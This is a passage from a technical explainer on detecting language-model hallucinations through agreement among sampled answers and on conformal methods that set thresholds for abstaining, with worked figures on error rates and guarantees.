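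The fall from 57.3 to 4.9 percent overstates how much agreement helped, because any refusal lowers the share of all questions that get a false answer. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have lowered that share to about 16 percent. The error rate among answered questions, which random refusal would leave about the same, fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent.

Pandey and colleagues do not report what the five remaining errors were. They could be repeated errors, but some may be answers on which five samples agreed by chance and a larger number would not have. Five out of 59 is 8 percent, which fits the 5 to 11 percent of errors that Tan and colleagues found to be repeated in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In most of the larger models, 20 to 30 percent of errors were repeated, so the same method would probably remove a smaller share of their errors.

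Abstention cut confident false answers from 75.0 to 2.6 percent on 76 questions with false premises, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. But refusing was the right response to every one of these questions, so a system that never answered would have had a perfect score.

The audit also shows why anyone testing a detector should state which answer they grade. On school mathematics problems, agreement had an AUROC of 0.79 when the researchers graded a free-form answer, but 0.87 when they graded the most common answer among the samples.

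### Sets of answers from text alone

Conformal methods use graded questions to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. They assume that the graded questions and later ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that both come from the same source and that their order doesn't matter.

Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, developed a text-only method called LofreeCP. It returns a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one with probability of at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. (The literature calls this probability "coverage", which here means the share of questions answered.) Each sampled answer *y* gets a score, and a lower score means more confidence:

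$$N(x, y) = -F(y) + \lambda_1 H(x) - \lambda_2 S(y)$$

*F* is the answer's share of the samples, *H* is the entropy of the samples, and *S* is the answer's similarity to the most common answer. Many answers have the same share, so *H* and *S* help break ties. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> come from separate validation questions.

To set the threshold, one scores the true answer to each of *n* graded questions and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 graded questions and an α of 0.2, the threshold is the 80th score. For a new question, the set contains every sampled answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

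If the true answer never appears in the samples, its score is infinite. For the model that always answers "aluminum", the set can contain only aluminum, which makes the answer look certain. The guarantee allows this, as long as the set misses the true answer on no more than a share α of questions. If the samples miss the true answer more often than that, no finite threshold can meet the limit. On 8 percent of questions, the invented model never gives the true answer, so LofreeCP could not achieve an α of 5 percent for it.

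Su and colleagues report results for Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA at limits from 20 to 45 percent. The sets contained an average of 2.2 answers at 20 percent and 0.66 at 45 percent, so some sets at the looser limit were empty.

### A threshold for refusing to answer

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to a system that either gives one answer or refuses. They generated an answer with Gemini Pro at temperature zero and ten more at 0.9, then prompted the model to compare them. The score is the number of samples that match the original answer, and the system refuses if the score is below a threshold λ.

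Let *W*(λ) be the number of wrong answers that the system would still give to *n* graded questions. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \leq \alpha$$

The added 1 allows for the next answer being wrong. With 99 graded questions and a limit of 10 percent, the system can give at most nine wrong answers.

The guarantee limits wrong answers to at most a share α of all questions, on average over possible sets of graded questions and new questions. An unlucky set of graded questions can still produce a threshold that is too low. A guarantee that holds for 95 percent of possible graded sets requires a larger safety margin. With 800 graded questions, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires a margin of 4.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for the average guarantee. Tighter bounds than Hoeffding's exist.

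At a limit of 10 percent on TriviaQA, the text-only system refused every question, whether it had 300 or 800 graded examples. This implies that it would have exceeded the limit even if it had answered only when all ten samples matched. Repeated errors probably explain this, but the model may also have judged some different answers to match. With 800 examples, two versions that used token probabilities to get finer scores refused 65 and 54 percent of the questions.

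The text-only system did much better on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. With 3,200 graded examples and a limit of 5 percent, it refused 41 percent of the questions and gave wrong answers to 1.5 percent. Errors shared by all the samples must have been rare on this task.

### Why the guarantee does not cover repeated errors

A limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions is easier to meet than the same limit as a share of answered questions. The table compares the two limits for the invented model, whose unanimous answers are wrong 12 percent of the time. The system uses only agreement and does not distinguish among answers that vary.

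| Limit | Applied to all questions | Applied to answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Answer if unanimous | Answer if unanimous |
| 10% | Answer if unanimous | Refuse every question |
| 5% | Refuse every question | Refuse every question |

Agreement alone can't bring the error rate among answered questions down to 5 percent, so a system held to that limit has to refuse every question. If wrong answers were instead limited to 5 percent of all questions, the system could meet the limit by refusing every question without a unanimous answer, plus a random three in eight of the rest. It would then answer 42.5 percent of the questions, but 12 percent of those answers would still be wrong.

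The conformal guarantee holds on average over all questions, so it doesn't limit the error rate within a particular group. With a limit of 10 percent among all questions, the guarantee still holds when the system lets through all 80 repeated errors in 1,000 questions, which is an error rate of 8 percent.

One can set a separate threshold for unanimous answers but not for repeated errors, because identifying repeated errors requires knowing which answers are wrong. The threshold for unanimous answers needs a score that includes information other than agreement, such as a second model's answer or an evidence check. In the first example, detector B reduced the error rate among unanimous answers from 12 to 2 percent, so it could meet a 5 percent limit with enough graded examples.

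### Limits on the answers a system gives

Some newer methods directly limit the error rate among accepted answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does this for question answering, and *SCOPE* (2026) does it for models that judge other models' answers. This rate is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it if it removes proportionally more correct answers than wrong ones.

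*I-CALM* (2026) sets a threshold on stated confidence using an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers. If a system accepts 59 graded answers and none is wrong, the binomial distribution gives 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below 5 percent. But trying ten thresholds and keeping the best gives ten chances of a lucky result. The Bonferroni correction for this raises the number of error-free answers needed from 59 to 104.

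These methods can't add information that the score lacks, so a weak score leads to more refusals. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) limits confident errors in step-by-step reasoning, and its system refused more questions on harder tasks as the limit became stricter.

A threshold may also fail when the questions change. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports that when a non-generative model's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong 3.9 percent of the time on a set of biology questions, 7.5 percent on cybersecurity and 38.1 percent on questions about scientific literature, though the last figure covers only 21 answers. Changes to the model can cause the same problem. Pandey and colleagues warn that Apple's model may behave differently after an update, and they did not record which version they tested. Anyone using their threshold after an update would need to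 grade new answers to check whether it still worked.
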